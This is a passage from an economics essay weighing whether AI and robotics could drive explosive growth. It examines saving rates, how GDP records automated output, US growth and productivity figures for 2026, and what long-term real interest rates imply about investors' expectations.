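Demand would fall short only if owners wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest. This can happen in recessions, but it is hard to imagine when a new robot pays for itself within months. In the longer run, investors need to expect that someone will buy the final products. If a few very rich owners had everything they wanted and nobody else had any income, there would be little reason to build another factory, unless a state wanted its output for weapons or prestige. Taxes that gave everyone a share would solve this problem, because most people want much more than they have.

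A more serious possibility is that the country will save too little to fund explosive growth. American households saved 4.1% of their income in October 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Even with companies' savings included, the country puts at most about a tenth of its output into expansion. At Binder's central rate, growth of 30% a year would take about a third of output.

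Automation might itself close part of the gap by shifting income to owners, if they save more than workers. In the invented example of Edhan and Hellman's trap, workers save 5% of their income and owners save 30%, so the economy saves 15% when owners receive 40% of all income. If automation raised the owners' share to 90%, the economy would save 27.5%, and if all of that went into expansion, output would grow by about 24% a year. For 30% growth, owners would have to save about 36% of their income.

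Sharing the gains would slow growth somewhat. If the government took a fifth of the owners' income and gave it to people who saved only 5%, growth in the same example would fall from 24% to about 20%. Voters might gladly accept that. A democracy could therefore end up well below explosive growth because people preferred to consume more of the output now.

The higher returns might persuade owners to save more, as Binder expects, or make them feel rich enough to save less. Economists have no experience of returns this high to show which would happen, so limited saving seems a better reason than limited demand to doubt that growth would reach 30%.

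### Would GDP record the growth?

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Economists usually forecast GDP, whereas Binder counts physical output. An industry adds to GDP growth only in proportion to what people spend on its products.

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth could be right even if machine-made goods doubled every year, but only if those goods made up no more than 3.5% of spending, assuming the rest of the economy didn't shrink. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery alone makes up 17% of output. GDP might badly understate an industrial explosion after several doublings, when goods had become extremely cheap, but the beginning would almost certainly show up in the figures.

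Statisticians may also undercount what AI produces inside a company. When a firm writes software for its own use, statisticians estimate the software's value mainly from what it cost to make. If AI writes a program for $10,000 that would once have cost $1 million, they may record only a small investment unless they adjust for the fall in the price of such software.

If the economy changes enough, GDP might stop being a useful measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some of the participants with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still matter, partly because nobody knows whether it would include production in space.

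### What happened to the economy in 2026?

American growth picked up during 2026 but stayed within its normal range. The economy grew at annual rates of 2.1% and 2.2% in the first two quarters (Zahn, *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*) and 4.3% in the third (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so output rose by only about 1.1% in the third quarter. With explosive growth, it would rise by about 6.8% every quarter.

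Investment in AI grew much faster than the economy. The first official estimate for the third quarter, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), shows investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026.

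The contribution is this small partly because the United States imports many of its chips. When a company imports a $30,000 chip and installs it, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Spending on imported chips therefore raises the investment figures without directly raising American output. Zahn suggests that these imports pushed down the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, but that leaves out the matching increase in investment.

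Spending on data centres can raise GDP before anyone does anything useful with them. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better sign of AI's usefulness. It rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

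That is a real improvement, but about half of the period since 2019 came before businesses had much use for AI. In manufacturing, which matters most for the argument about machines building machines, productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the figures began in 1947. Automation would tend to lower that share, but it was already falling long before AI could do office work.

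Most American businesses still don't use AI. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 put the share that do at about a quarter, though it was more than 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same as before.

Even where people use AI heavily, final output can rise much less than the amount of work done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. The number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

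This is good evidence that automating one part of a job doesn't multiply the job's output, which fits the economists' comparisons with earlier technologies. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI also did the deciding, checking and selling. The national figures have a similar limit. They show that AI had not caused anything like explosive growth by late 2026, but hardly anyone who argues that it eventually will would have expected it by then, because robots still couldn't do most of the physical work. Even in Cunningham's imaginary economy with a 20-year lag, growth in the first year is only 1.5%.

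### What do long-term interest rates imply?

If investors expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates should be much higher than they are. People who expect to be many times richer in 20 years have little reason to save at a low rate, while companies would want to borrow heavily to build robots. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that investors who feared AI would kill everyone would also save less, so low rates suggest that investors don't expect that either.

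Binder's formula for how fast people would choose to grow, turned around, gives the real interest rate $r$, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

As before, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\eta$ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

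A 30-year bond should reflect what investors expect over the whole period. The table applies the formula to a case in which consumption grows either by 2% a year throughout, or by 2% a year for 20 years and then by 30% a year for ten.

| Chance that explosive growth starts in 20 years | Real return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% a year |
| 10% | 3.3% a year |
| 50% | 5.1% a year |
| Certain | 12.3% a year |

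In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. Investors would probably have demanded more if they thought explosive growth by the mid-2040s was as likely as not. But we can't tell from bond yields whether they gave it a 10% chance or none, because a 10% chance would raise interest rates by only about 0.3 points, and many other things can move rates that much. 30-year bonds also mature too early to show whether investors expect explosive growth to start in the 2060s.

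The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of robots, other people might save more out of fear for their jobs, which could keep rates low even if investors expected a boom. A rise in ordinary interest rates would be just as hard to interpret. In late 2026, markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate for the second time in four months, but Zahn links this to inflation after the Iran war.

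Bond investors may be wrong. An investor who was sure of explosive growth could bet on higher long-term interest rates, but other investors might take years to agree, and a fund manager who lost money for that long would probably be fired before the bet paid off.
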